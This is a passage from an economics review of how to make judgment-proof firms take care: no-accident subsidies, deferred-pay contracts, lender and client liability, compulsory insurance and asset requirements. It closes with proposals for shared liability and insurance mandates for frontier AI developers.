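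Hiriart and Martimort (2004) show that the best policy gives a low-cost firm an extra reward when no accident happens. The reward must be large enough that the firm does at least as well by revealing its costs as by exaggerating them. In the example, it would have to be worth $20 million more to the firm, on average, than the terms for high-cost firms. Paying the firm a higher price for its output would work less well, because the state would seize that money after an accident.

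The extra reward leads low-cost firms to take more care than they would if the government knew their costs. High-cost firms receive a smaller reward and take less care, so low-cost firms have less to gain by posing as them. The government also has high-cost firms produce less than would otherwise be efficient. Low-cost firms are therefore safer, even though accidents are no easier for them to prevent in the model.

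In that model, a firm can cut its production costs without neglecting safety. Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, studied a public utility for which the two goals conflict. Letting the utility keep what it saves encourages it to become more efficient, but may also lead it to take too many risks. Laffont concluded that the regulator should reward cost-cutting less strongly, so that inducing safety costs less.

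Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, note that Laffont analyzed only two extreme cases and treated the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. With a more general model, they find that a regulator can always encourage both kinds, though sometimes only by leaving the firm a larger rent. The regulator should ask for less cost-cutting than in the first best, as Laffont advised, when harder cost-cutting increases the limited-liability rent, and for more when it reduces that rent.

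Hiriart and Thomas assume that the firm can choose only between two levels of safety and that the harm is large enough to make the higher one worthwhile. Their result therefore shows that cost-cutting and safety are compatible once the government has decided to pay for safety, but not that paying is worthwhile when public money is expensive.

### Should profits count in full?

One argument for equal weights is that safety policy shouldn't also have to produce a fair distribution of income. The firm's owners are members of society, and if the subsidy makes them too rich, the government can tax them. Johansson and Kriström describe research in which income taxes can undo a public project's unwanted effects on distribution, though they consider this hard to do in practice.

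A tax on the subsidy wouldn't recover the money. If the state took 25 per cent of a $900 million subsidy, the firm would keep only $675 million, which is too little to make it take efficient care. To correct this, the state would have to raise the subsidy to $1,200 million, and it would still pay $900 million after tax. The state could recover the money only by taxing the owners in a way that didn't reduce what they gain when the firm avoids an accident.

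Other economists defend equal weights by arguing that public money has no extra cost. Taxing the rich more heavily discourages some work but makes the result more equal. Bos, van der Pol and Romijn argue that if a government has chosen its taxes well, the last dollar of revenue does as much good through greater equality as it does harm through lost work. Jacobs also argues that a dollar of public money costs society one dollar, and the Dutch government has taken his advice. Boardman and colleagues criticize Bos and his co-authors in *Efficiency without Apology*, and Johansson and Kriström find problems with Jacobs's method.

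Even if Bos and his co-authors are right about taxes in general, their argument gives this subsidy little support. It relies on taxation making society more equal, whereas a no-accident subsidy takes money from taxpayers and gives it to shareholders, who tend to be richer. If the shareholders live abroad, a government that considers only its own citizens would give their gains no weight.

Under the first-best policy in the example, 97 cents of every dollar the government spends makes the owners richer. When a government builds a bridge, by contrast, most of the money pays for labour and materials. A small difference between the value of public money and the value of profits therefore matters far more for this policy than for most public spending.

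Industry influence could push a regulator towards paying too much. Boyer and Porrini compare a regulator that values a firm's rent correctly with one captured by the industry, which overvalues it. Sproul and Zilberman point out that polluting industries prefer subsidies to taxes, so firms have reason to lobby for subsidies. Firms also have reason to exaggerate the harm they could do, because each extra million of claimed harm would add a million to the first-best subsidy.

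A government could instead justify a larger subsidy by giving extra weight to the victims. To include this weight in their formula, Hiriart and Martimort multiply the harm by it and divide by 1 + λ. At a λ of 0.02, counting each dollar of harm as $1.50 would raise the best subsidy in the example from $535 million to almost $1 billion. At a λ of 0.3, however, no subsidy would be worth paying unless the government counted each dollar of harm as more than $5.50.

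## Repeated payments, new entrants and hidden accidents

In Strand's model, a firm runs a dangerous business once and then either collects the subsidy or loses everything. But a chemical plant may run for decades, so the state also has to decide how to reward a firm for a long record without accidents and how to treat it after an accident.

In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) worked out the best contract for a manager who has no money of her own and runs a profitable operation that occasionally causes a very large loss. She can make losses rarer through effort that nobody else observes, but an investor, an insurer or society at large has to bear the losses. The contract promises her rewards that grow while no accident occurs and fall when one does.

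### How deferred pay gives the manager something to lose

In the model, accidents happen at random at a low, steady rate, and the manager either takes care or neglects it. Neglect saves her B a year and causes Δ extra accidents a year. For each extra accident she therefore gains

b = B/Δ

and she takes care only if an accident costs her at least that much. Suppose neglect would save her $2 million a year and raise the yearly risk of an accident from 2 to 12 per cent. Dividing $2 million by 0.10 gives a b of $20 million.

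Since she owns nothing, all she can lose is pay that she expects but hasn't yet received. The contract in effect keeps an account for her, with a balance w equal to the present value of her expected future pay. Each accident takes b out of the account. Until she starts drawing pay, the balance grows each safe year by about

ρw + qb

where ρ is the return she demands for waiting and q is the accident rate. The first term is interest, and the second makes up for the chance of losing b. If ρ is 10 per cent and q is 2 per cent, a balance of $20 million grows at first by $2.4 million a year and reaches $40 million after about six safe years.

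If she received her pay every year, she could spend it before an accident happened. Deferring her pay builds up a sum that she can lose under the contract, even though she started with nothing.

Delaying payments has a drawback because the manager is more impatient than the investor and wants a higher return than the investor could earn on the same money. Once the balance reaches a certain threshold, this drawback outweighs the benefit of further delay, and payments begin. If the threshold is $60 million, she then draws $6.4 million a year and the balance stays at $60 million. An accident cuts it to $40 million, and she receives nothing for nearly four years while she rebuilds it.

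Here a firm chooses between only two levels of care, so its stake just has to outweigh the savings from neglect. A stake of $20 million can therefore be enough to make the firm careful, even if an accident would do $1,000 million of harm. In Strand's model, care varies by degrees, and a firm will pay for every worthwhile precaution only if its stake equals the harm.

### When the firm shrinks and when it may grow

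After an accident, the manager still needs a balance of at least b, or she has too little reason to prevent the next one. If she had less than 2b beforehand, the accident leaves her with less than b. The contract then shrinks the business, because neglecting a smaller business saves her less. The share that survives is

(w − b)/b

If the balance is $30 million, an accident reduces it to $10 million. That is enough to keep her careful in a business half the size, so half of the business closes. If another accident followed a year later, about seven-eighths of what was left would close.

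Biais and colleagues show that the best contract shrinks the business only as a last resort, because closing part of a profitable operation wastes money. The contract almost never has to close the business completely.

The same logic limits growth. In a business twice as large, the manager can save twice as much by neglecting safety and so needs twice as much at stake. Unless expansion is very cheap, the business expands only after going long enough without an accident. It starts expanding before the manager starts drawing pay, because growth increases the total to be shared and so reduces the loss from waiting.

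If expansion is cheap, the business eventually grows without limit when it can expand at a yearly rate g that satisfies

g > q²/(ρ − g + q)

Growth of about 0.35 per cent a year is enough with one accident every 50 years, as in the example, and about 1.9 per cent with one every 20 years. A business that can hardly grow eventually shrinks to nothing, because each run of accidents removes part of it and nothing replaces the loss.

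Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) argue in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* that ordinary financial contracts could produce the same result. The firm borrows to set up a cash reserve that matches the manager's balance. It pays the first $20 million of any accident from the reserve, and an insurer pays the rest. If an accident does $1,000 million of harm and the insurer accepts a 5 per cent return, the annual premium falls from $18.6 million to $16.6 million as the reserve rises from $20 million to $60 million. The contract requires the firm to shrink if the reserve runs too low.

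In their later paper, they compare this clause to rules that limit a bank's size to a multiple of its capital. They argue that such rules are not enough without regulation of managers' pay, which should depend on long records and fall after large losses.

### Paying in every safe year

Sproul and Zilberman say their subsidy amounts to an "ex ante bribe", which becomes very expensive over many years. If the state paid the firm in the earlier example $900 million after each safe year, it would pay $9 billion over ten safe years.

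Deferring payment removes most of that cost. Suppose an accident also ends the firm's right to future subsidies, and another firm with the same assets takes over the plant. A firm that has just finished a safe year then stands to lose future subsidies as well as this year's payment.

If the firm has a stake of $1,000 million and takes efficient care, it expects to end each year with $925 million after the cost of care. If its owners discount the future at 10 per cent, the right to operate for another year is worth about $841 million to them, including the assets they leave in the firm. They also withdraw about $9 million of earnings on those assets. A subsidy of $150 million is then enough to bring the stake to $1,000 million.

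| Full subsidy for the firm with $100 million | Separate subsidy each year | An accident ends eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a safe year ($ million) | 900 | 150 |
| Expected net public outlay per year ($ million) | 850 | 138 |
| λ above which it is worse than no subsidy | 0.025 | 0.20 |

This greatly affects the case for the subsidy. A λ of 0.20 is close to the Australian estimates but below the 0.3 that Boyer and Porrini cite. For accidents ten times rarer, the last figure in the table falls to about 0.024, and the state pays almost $90 million a year to prevent one accident every 200 years.

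*Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) explains why rewards are usually more expensive than penalties. A government can repeat the threat of a penalty for as long as people comply, but it has to pay a new reward each time. Deferring rewards gives them some of the same advantage, because the state can put the $841 million at risk every year without paying it every year.

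Costs rise again if the state can't tell firms apart. Sproul and Zilberman point out that it must then pay every firm the subsidy that the most expensive firm needs. Suppose ten firms own $100 million each, and one could do $1,000 million of harm while the others could do $300 million each. If the state could set each firm's yearly subsidy separately, it would pay the most dangerous firm $900 million and the others $200 million each, a total of $2.7 billion. If it couldn't identify the dangerous firm, it would have to offer all ten $900 million, a total of $9 billion.

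As an alternative, they propose compulsory mutual insurance. Each firm receives a payment equal to the industry's average expected damage and pays for all the damage it does, so safer firms gain at the expense of riskier ones and the public pays nothing on average. But this does little for firms whose assets fall far short of the harm they could cause. If an accident does $1 billion of damage and average expected damage is $50 million, a firm would still need $950 million of its own to cover the accident. Charging premiums to finance a larger payment would not help, because the premiums would reduce the assets the firm has to lose.

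### New entrants

A subsidy that makes firms more careful also makes the business more attractive. Baumol and Oates set out this problem for pollution subsidies in their textbook *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. Each firm may pollute less, but the subsidy draws in more firms, so total pollution can rise. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that economists who study pollution generally conclude that governments should reward activities that benefit others and penalise those that harm them. Wittman made this argument in 1984.

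In the example, a place in the programme is worth about $750 million to a new firm, even if an accident ends eligibility. A business with no profits would be worth running just to collect the subsidy, though it would cost society $75 million a year in care and expected harm.

Under liability alone, firms that do more harm than good can also enter the market, because a judgment-proof firm ignores most of the harm it could cause. Sproul and Zilberman conclude that only strict liability produces the right mix of firms unless the government can identify these firms or keep them out, but this holds only if firms can pay for the harm they cause.

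A government that already licenses each nuclear plant can limit the subsidy to plants it wants. But it then has to judge whether a plant's benefits exceed its costs, which it didn't need to know to set the subsidy. It should also fix the subsidy before firms choose their designs. If the payment rose with the harm a plant could do, a firm could earn more by building a more dangerous one.

The government could instead auction licences to recover some of the windfall. As with an entry fee, the winners would have to pay with money from outside the firm. But owners who could find $750 million for a licence could pledge that money against accidents instead, and the firm would then need little or no subsidy.

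### Hidden accidents

A firm with $100 million that faces liability alone would gain at most $100 million by hiding an accident. If a subsidy raises its stake to the full $1,000 million, it would gain up to that much by hiding the accident or blaming someone else. Any policy that gives firms a strong reason to prevent accidents also gives them a strong reason to conceal those that happen. A rich firm under strict liability, with no subsidy, would have just as much reason to hide one.

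Concealment can make the harm worse. Sproul and Zilberman write that during the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, the company denied the leak and didn't tell doctors what the victims had inhaled. A firm can't hide an explosion for long, but it may be able to hide a slow leak into groundwater for years or blame it on a neighbour.

Overlooking an accident and blaming a firm that had none both weaken the firm's incentive to avoid accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that rewarding someone who broke a rule dilutes the incentive to comply just as much as failing to reward someone who kept it. Similarly, if one accident in ten escapes notice and the state wrongly blames the firm in one safe year out of twenty, a nominal stake of $1,000 million gives the firm only as much incentive as an error-free stake of $850 million.

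The state can limit concealment by letting a firm that reports an accident keep some money. Suppose a firm has a one in five chance of hiding an accident successfully. To keep the firm's stake at $1,000 million, the state must raise the one-year subsidy from $900 million to $1,150 million, so that a safe firm ends up with $1,250 million. A firm that hides an accident then expects to keep a fifth of this, or $250 million. If the state leaves $250 million to any firm that reports an accident and takes everything from any firm it catches hiding one, the firm expects the same amount either way. Leaving it slightly more would make it prefer to report. This policy costs the public almost nothing extra, because firms would otherwise have kept the same amount on average by hiding accidents. Rescuers also learn of the danger sooner.

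Deferring payments also helps. If the state holds each payment for ten years, a firm whose leak is discovered in the eighth year still loses the payment. The owners would want compensation for the wait, so deferral works best for harms that usually surface within a few years.

The state can also pay the subsidy only after inspectors have found no accident, which gives the firm a reason to let them in. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe that under an ordinary reward, a firm that nobody inspects fares as badly as one that did not comply, whereas under an ordinary penalty it fares as well as one that complied. A subsidy that the state pays unless it discovers an accident lacks this advantage of rewards, because the firm gains by keeping inspectors away.

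### Promises the state may break

The firm has to believe that the state will pay it after safe years and take its assets after an accident. The state may be tempted to break either promise when the time comes.

Once a firm has spent money on care and had a safe year, the state gains nothing more by paying the subsidy for that year. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest warn that whoever promises a reward may want to keep it. A government short of money could call a minor spill an accident and save $900 million. If firms thought they had only an 80 per cent chance of receiving a one-year subsidy, the stake would fall to $820 million and the accident probability would rise from 5 to 5.9 per cent.

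Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest add that a reward works fully only if the budget could cover everyone who might earn it. For ten firms like the one in the example, the state would need a budget of $9 billion, even though it would expect to pay $8.55 billion.

An independent trustee could hold the money and release it under rules fixed in advance. Paying in advance, as Sproul and Zilberman suggest, also removes the risk that the state will refuse to pay later, but the state must then provide the full amount at the start.

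The promise to confiscate may be harder to keep. After an accident, a government may want to rescue a firm that employs thousands of people or supplies a city's electricity. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can commit fully to the contract. Otherwise, the two sides might later agree not to shrink a profitable business, and a manager who expected this would take less care.

Deferral makes this problem worse, because the less the state pays each year, the more the programme depends on the state's willingness to take away the owners' right to continue after an accident. In the programme with a $150 million subsidy, that right makes up most of the owners' stake. If the owners expected a 30 per cent chance that the state would let them continue after an accident, their stake would fall to roughly $750 million, and the accident probability would rise to about 6.3 per cent.

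The state may be able to punish the owners without closing the plant, by cancelling their shares and selling the business to new owners who would keep the workers and equipment. This works if other people can run the plant safely. In the model of Biais and colleagues, nobody else has the manager's skills, so the contract has to shrink the business instead.

### Paying firms not to do harm

Many people will object to paying firms to avoid harm, even if the policy works. Governments punish thieves but do not pay everyone else for not stealing, and a firm that could poison a river has no obvious claim to public money for leaving it clean.

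Wittman pointed out a practical reason for this habit. Theft is rarer than honesty, so a state that punishes thieves handles fewer cases than one that rewards honest people. By the same reasoning, a state that pays the 95 firms out of 100 that avoid accidents handles far more cases than one that fines the other five.

Current law leans the same way. Dari-Mattiacci (2009) observes in *Negative Liability* that people who cause harm generally have to compensate their victims, but no general rule entitles people who benefit others to payment. He explains the difference by intent, incentives and evidence.

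De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci nevertheless find two situations where rewards are better than penalties. One is when lawmakers don't know what to demand of each person, so penalties would fall on people who could not have complied. This applies only partly to dangerous firms. The state often doesn't know which precautions a firm should take, but it can penalise the firm for the accident itself if the firm can pay.

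The other is when the law requires much more from some people than from others, as when a road has to cross a particular family's land. Compensation then spreads the burden more fairly. A power company that must take unusually costly precautions so that a whole region can have electricity might make a similar claim. But that would justify paying only for the precautions, which cost $25 million a year in the example, and not the rest of the $138 million, let alone the $850 million that separate yearly subsidies would cost.

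The argument for the larger payment depends on the firm's limited assets, because the usual preference for penalties assumes that the wrongdoer can pay them. When a firm can't, the state has to weigh the unfairness of paying the firm against the unfairness of leaving its neighbours exposed to accidents that the firm has little reason to prevent. The state can avoid both by refusing the firm a licence, if the public can do without what the firm provides.

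## Putting other parties' money behind the firm

A no-accident subsidy uses public money to give a firm more to lose. Many economists and lawyers would rather make someone else liable for the harm that the firm can't pay for. Banks, parent companies, large customers and insurers often have far more money than the firm, and they already influence how it operates.

Making another party liable for harm the firm cannot pay for can lead to efficient care at no cost to taxpayers. Suppose the law makes a bank pay the $900 million of harm that the firm in the example cannot, and the bank can see how careful the firm is. If the firm takes no care, the bank expects to pay $90 million. If the firm takes efficient care, which costs $25 million, the bank expects to pay $45 million, and the firm's own expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. Spending $25 million on care therefore reduces their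 combined expected losses by $50 million, so the bank will make efficient care a condition of the loan. The accident probability falls to 5 per cent, as it does with the $900 million subsidy.

The bank also charges the firm for the liability that remains. Running the business then costs the firm $75 million in care and expected harm, the same as it costs society, so the firm stays in business only if the business is worth at least that much.

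### Lenders who can see what the firm does

American courts applied this idea under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up. In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont (1994) describe a 1985 case in which Mellon Bank had to pay because it had closely supervised a polluting borrower. Two other lenders that had been less involved did not have to pay, so a bank could protect itself by knowing less about its borrowers.

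In the Fleet Factors case a few years later, an appeals court held that a lender could be liable if its role in a firm's finances gave it the ability to influence how the firm treated its waste. Critics warned that banks would stop lending to such firms. Judge Kravitch replied that banks would instead investigate borrowers' waste treatment, charge careless firms more, and insist on improvements. The decision alarmed the banking industry, and Congress narrowed lenders' liability in 1996.

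Boyer and Laffont's model supports the judge only when the bank is well informed. If the bank can observe both the firm's profits and its care, making the bank fully liable leads it to finance the right projects and insist on efficient care. Without liability, even a bank that controls the firm may choose too little care because, like the firm, it doesn't pay for harm that exceeds the firm's assets.

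If the bank can't observe profits, the firm can keep some of them. A fully liable bank then bears all the harm but collects only part of the gains, so it refuses to finance some projects that are worth more than they cost. Boyer and Laffont find that making the bank liable for only part of the harm works better.

If the bank can't observe how much care the firm takes, making the bank fully liable stops too many projects, and too many of those that go ahead are still run carelessly. Partial liability can correct this when a project is valuable enough. For less valuable projects, a bank with enough liability to encourage care would refuse to lend, so the government would also have to subsidize the investment.

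### How a liable lender can make the firm less careful

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders liable can increase the number of accidents. A bank that might have to pay for an accident has to recover the expected cost from its borrower. It can collect only when no accident happens, because an accident leaves the borrower with nothing.

Suppose competing banks can't observe care, and the law makes the lender pay L towards an accident after the firm has lost everything. Leaving aside the repayment of the loan itself, the bank breaks even if it adds a charge c to what the firm owes in safe years, where

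c = p · L / (1 − p)

The firm now keeps only A − c if it has no accident and still keeps nothing if it has one, so its stake falls by c. If the bank's liability L is $400 million, its charge c is about $43 million. This reduces the stake of a firm with $100 million in assets to $57 million and raises the accident probability from 9.5 to 9.7 per cent. If the bank is liable for the whole $900 million shortfall, the charge reaches $100 million, and the firm takes no care because it has nothing left to lose.

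This charge has the opposite effect of a no-accident subsidy because it reduces what the firm has after a safe year. Victims still gain from the bank's liability. When L is $400 million, they can collect $500 million after an accident instead of $100 million.

Pitchford concludes that the most efficient rule is partial lender liability, or an equivalent requirement that owners invest a minimum amount in the firm. Suppose the owners have another $150 million that they could keep out of victims' reach. A partly liable bank will want them to invest it in the firm, which would raise the firm's stake to $250 million and reduce the accident probability to 8.75 per cent. Once the owners have invested everything, increasing the bank's liability only increases its charge. The government could require the investment directly, although partial liability can provide more money for victims.

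### When the lender or client sets the terms

A bank with many competitors has to pass on its expected liability in full. A bank whose borrower cannot borrow elsewhere may already be taking most of the borrower's profits, and would have to pay for accidents out of them. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, finds that when the lender has all the bargaining power, holding both it and the firm liable is better than holding only the firm liable. It is often best to set the liability above the actual harm. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also called *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepts that lenders' wealth and bargaining power reduce the perverse effect he had found.

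The liability may have to be much larger than the harm. Suppose a chemical company hires a contractor to dispose of its waste, and the contractor has no assets. The contractor faces the same risks and costs of care as the firm in the example. Many contractors want the work, so the company can set the terms, but it can't see how careful the contractor is. It can encourage care only by offering a bonus for avoiding an accident.

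The first $1 million of bonus costs the company about $900,000 on average, because the contractor would avoid an accident nine times out of ten anyway. This bonus reduces the accident probability by only 0.005 percentage points. That reduction is worth $50,000 to a company liable for the full $1 billion of harm, so the company offers no bonus. It would choose a bonus large enough for efficient care only if an accident cost it $20 billion, or twenty times the harm.

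The company faces the same problem as a state that pays a subsidy, but it cares more about the expense because it loses every dollar it gives the contractor.

Hiriart and Martimort show that a powerful client can also cancel the effect of a no-accident subsidy. If the state promised the contractor $1,000 million for avoiding an accident, the client could demand that money as a condition of giving the contractor the work. The contractor would then be no more careful than before. A court might find it hard to object, because a contract that pays less after safe years can look like an ordinary attempt to reward productivity.

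To prevent this, the state can combine the reward with a fine large enough to make the company want the contractor to be careful. The company can pay such a fine only if its own wealth is at least

w = (1 − β) · e² · ψ″(e)

where β is the contractor's bargaining power relative to the company's. If the company has all the power, β is zero, and efficient care in the example requires it to have about $18 billion. If the two have equal power, β is one and the company needs no wealth, because it has no reason to undo the subsidy. Extending liability is then useless.

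Hiriart and Martimort also find that the wealth needed grows in proportion to the number of clients who share a contractor. Each client tries to reduce the contractor's rent and ignores the effect on the others, so five clients would together need about $90 billion. They cite Boyd and Ingberman's argument that rich clients will also avoid contractors who serve poor ones, because they would have to pay the poor clients' share after an accident.

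These results suggest where extended liability is most useful. Hiriart and Martimort recommend it for lenders who have a unique relationship with a firm, and for transport, where small operators compete for work from large companies. After the tanker *Prestige* spilled its oil in 2002, governments decided to increase oil companies' contributions to an international compensation fund. Observers often saw this as a way to make them choose safer shippers.

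Extended liability can also help when the law forbids rewards. Hiriart and Martimort find that if the client has the bargaining power, and the client and the contractor have little money, increasing the client's liability in this case increases care. But if the contractor has the bargaining power, a fine that exceeds what it earns from the work reduces care, as in Pitchford's model.

### Which party to fine

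Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that the way the state divides a fine between a company and its contractor matters unless the company makes sure that the contractor can pay. Economists had long assumed that the division makes no difference, because the two can adjust their contract to move the cost.

If the state fines the company and the contractor $500 million each and the contractor has only $100 million, they lose $600 million between them. The company has no reason to make up the difference. If the company could pay, fining it the full $1,000 million would give it more reason to encourage care. Pommey therefore finds that the state should generally fine only the company when the contractor may be insolvent.

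For two partners who might both be unable to pay, Pommey recommends dividing the fine about equally. If the state fined one partner more heavily, the partners could agree to leave the profits with the other. But when a contractor has most of the bargaining power, fining only the company can lead to more care than is efficient. The total expected fine should then be smaller.

### Borrowing to keep assets from victims

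Firms can also use lenders to protect their assets from victims. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A medallion, the licence to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000, but owners borrowed so much against it that victims who won in court could collect little. Owners of large fleets also split their cabs among companies with two or three each.

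Che and Spier show that paying victims before lenders can make owners less careful. In their simplified example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value. The business earns another $200, and an accident would do $1,000 of harm. Effort costing the owner $18 would reduce the probability of an accident from 20 to 10 per cent. The following table shows what he owes if the lender expects him to take care.

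| Treatment of the loan after an accident | Debt if no accident happens | Owner's stake | Owner's gain from care, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender collects before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 |
| Victims collect before lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 |
| Lender also pays the remaining harm | $389 | $111 | $11.10 |

The owner takes care only when the lender is repaid first. The lender then faces no risk and charges no interest, so the owner has more to lose. In the other two cases, the lender charges for the risk, so taking care is not worth $18 to the owner.

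But if the lender is always paid before victims, the owner can borrow another $200 against his future earnings and spend it, which leaves him with nothing to lose. Che and Spier propose giving lenders priority only up to a fixed amount, in this case the $300 needed to buy the medallion. Lenders would rank behind victims for anything beyond that, so the owner would gain nothing from borrowing more.

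A firm could do the same with a no-accident subsidy. Suppose the firm due to receive $900 million promises $500 million of it to a lender in return for a loan, and distributes the borrowed cash to its owners. An accident would then cost the firm only $500 million, and the accident probability would rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent. The state would have to prevent firms from borrowing against the subsidy.

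### Why firms do not buy enough insurance

With liability insurance, an insurer agrees before any accident to pay for harm, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the injurer in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell proves that an injurer who cares only about average outcomes and can't pay for all the harm will buy no cover. People who dislike risk may buy some, but not if they own too little.

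A government can require firms to buy insurance. Shavell found that if the law requires full cover and insurers can observe care, firms take efficient care, because each precaution lowers their premium by as much as it lowers expected harm. If insurers can't observe care, full cover leaves firms with no financial reason to take any.

An insurer, like a government inspector, can check a plant's equipment more easily than its operators' training. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility with $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility might then neglect training and inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

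Insurance that leaves a firm exposed to bankruptcy weakens its incentive to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that the premium reduces what the firm can lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for insurance has only $170,000 left. If an accident would still bankrupt him, he has less reason to prevent it than before he bought the insurance. The liable bank's charge weakens care in the same way.

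Most of the laws Shavell examined require a firm's remaining assets and insurance cover together to reach a set total. Such laws would have the following effects on the firm with $100 million, whose accident probability without insurance is 9.5 per cent.

| Required total | Accident probability if the insurer observes care | Accident probability if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 7.5% | 9.7% |
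| $1,000 million | 5% | 10% |

Insurance also keeps firms out of businesses that do more harm than good, even if the insurer can't observe care, because a firm with full cover pays for the expected harm through its premium. In the example, the premium without observed care uses up the firm's entire $100 million. A business worth less than that would close, which is the right result given that it would take no care.

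Forbidding liability insurance could also make some injurers more careful. Someone who dislikes risk and would otherwise have bought cover has to protect his own assets by taking more care. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared insurance would weaken deterrence. But a ban gives no extra incentive to a firm that would never have bought cover.

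### Requiring firms to own more

A government could instead let firms operate only if they have enough assets of their own. This excludes the firms with the least to lose and doesn't make the remaining firms less careful. But it also excludes some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst accident. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but its expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would willingly pay that $100,000.

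Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm an accident would cause, because a firm with almost enough assets to pay for that harm already takes nearly efficient care and seldom enters a business that it should avoid. Excluding such a firm avoids little harm and may prevent a valuable business from operating.

Whether insurance or an asset requirement works better depends partly on how much care matters. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100, however much care people take. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. An asset requirement of 50 deters the first group, because someone with assets of 50 expects to lose 5, which is as much as they would gain. But it excludes people with assets below 50 who would gain 15. Full insurance costs 10,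 so it deters the first group while letting in anyone from the second group who can afford the premium.

The asset requirement can be better than insurance when care matters a lot and insurers can't observe it. Insurance may allow people who take no care to engage in the activity, and may weaken the incentives of those who would have been careful without it.

These results apply to individuals who can't use their gains from the activity to pay the premium. Shavell points out that firms can often borrow against future profits, so an insurance requirement is less likely to exclude worthwhile businesses. He also warns against either requirement when the potential victims are the firm's own customers. If customers know the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer.

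Firms may also respond to an asset requirement by raising more capital. If the owners of the firm in the example invested another $900 million, it would have the full $1,000 million to lose and would take efficient care without a subsidy. The real cost is what the owners give up by keeping the money in the firm. If that is 1 per cent a year, the requirement costs $9 million and saves $20.25 million. The requirement stops being worthwhile when the rate reaches 2.25 per cent, but some smaller increase in capital is worthwhile at rates up to 4.5 per cent.

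### Making AI developers pay for one another

Some proposals would apply these remedies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should pay the rest. He models this on the state guaranty associations that make insurance companies cover a failed competitor's obligations.

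Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He argues that developers would then monitor one another, share tools for controlling AI systems, and agree on safety practices and outside audits. They could also form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, as many large American law firms have done. Because such cooperation might violate antitrust law, he suggests an explicit exemption.

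One objection is that a developer will take more risks if its competitors have to pay for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is to make the competitors pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own money. This keeps that developer's stake from falling but doesn't increase it, so any improvement in care has to come from pressure by the competitors.

Suppose ten firms like the one in the example adopt this scheme. If one has an accident, the other nine must pay $100 million each, which is all they own, so a single accident bankrupts the industry. Reducing one firm's risk by a percentage point would lower the expected payments of each of the others by $1 million. Together they would gain $9 million, but a firm acting alone would spend no more than $1 million on the reduction. They therefore need to agree to share the cost of monitoring, and they may not want to reveal to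 competitors how their systems work.

Friedman's risk formula could also leave out the care that matters most. A developer that tested a model for longer to find dangerous abilities would owe the same share if its computing power, model size and revenue stayed the same. It could reduce its share by using less computing power, even if that did not make its models safer.

Friedman acknowledges that bankrupting the responsible developer could sometimes backfire, for example if it were about to make an important safety discovery. He considers making the others pay sooner and treating their payments as loans, which would preserve more of the developer's incentive to be careful. He also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

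### Insurance for AI catastrophes

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He argues that insurers can reduce accidents by inspecting clients, setting safety conditions, charging riskier clients more, and paying for safety research. Whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates depends on the risk and on how the insurance market works.

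Trout says insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks he has in mind, and he doesn't expect a suitable insurer to emerge unless the government intervenes. His mandate would cover only catastrophes, since he thinks insurers can do less to improve safety where accidents are small or harm a firm's own customers. In those cases, market pressure already gives firms more reason to be careful.

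Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win business, and he notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented cases. These critics have also found insurers that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk. A mutual's members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to insist on real precautions.

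Trout would forbid developers to meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. If a developer put $10 million into a captive that promised to pay $1 billion, victims would gain little protection and the developer would still have little to lose.

The hardest problem is pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. The premium encourages care only if it falls when a developer becomes safer. If the firm in the example had full cover but the insurer noticed only half of each reduction in risk, the firm would reduce its accident probability to 7.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. If the insurer noticed nothing, the firm would take no care, even if the premium were accurate for the industry as a whole.

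Trout also considers the objections that insurers would lobby for their own interests and that an insurance mandate might crowd out direct regulation. Crowding out regulation would be especially harmful if insurers judged AI risk poorly, because developers would then face neither strict rules nor accurate premiums.

### When no private insurer can pay

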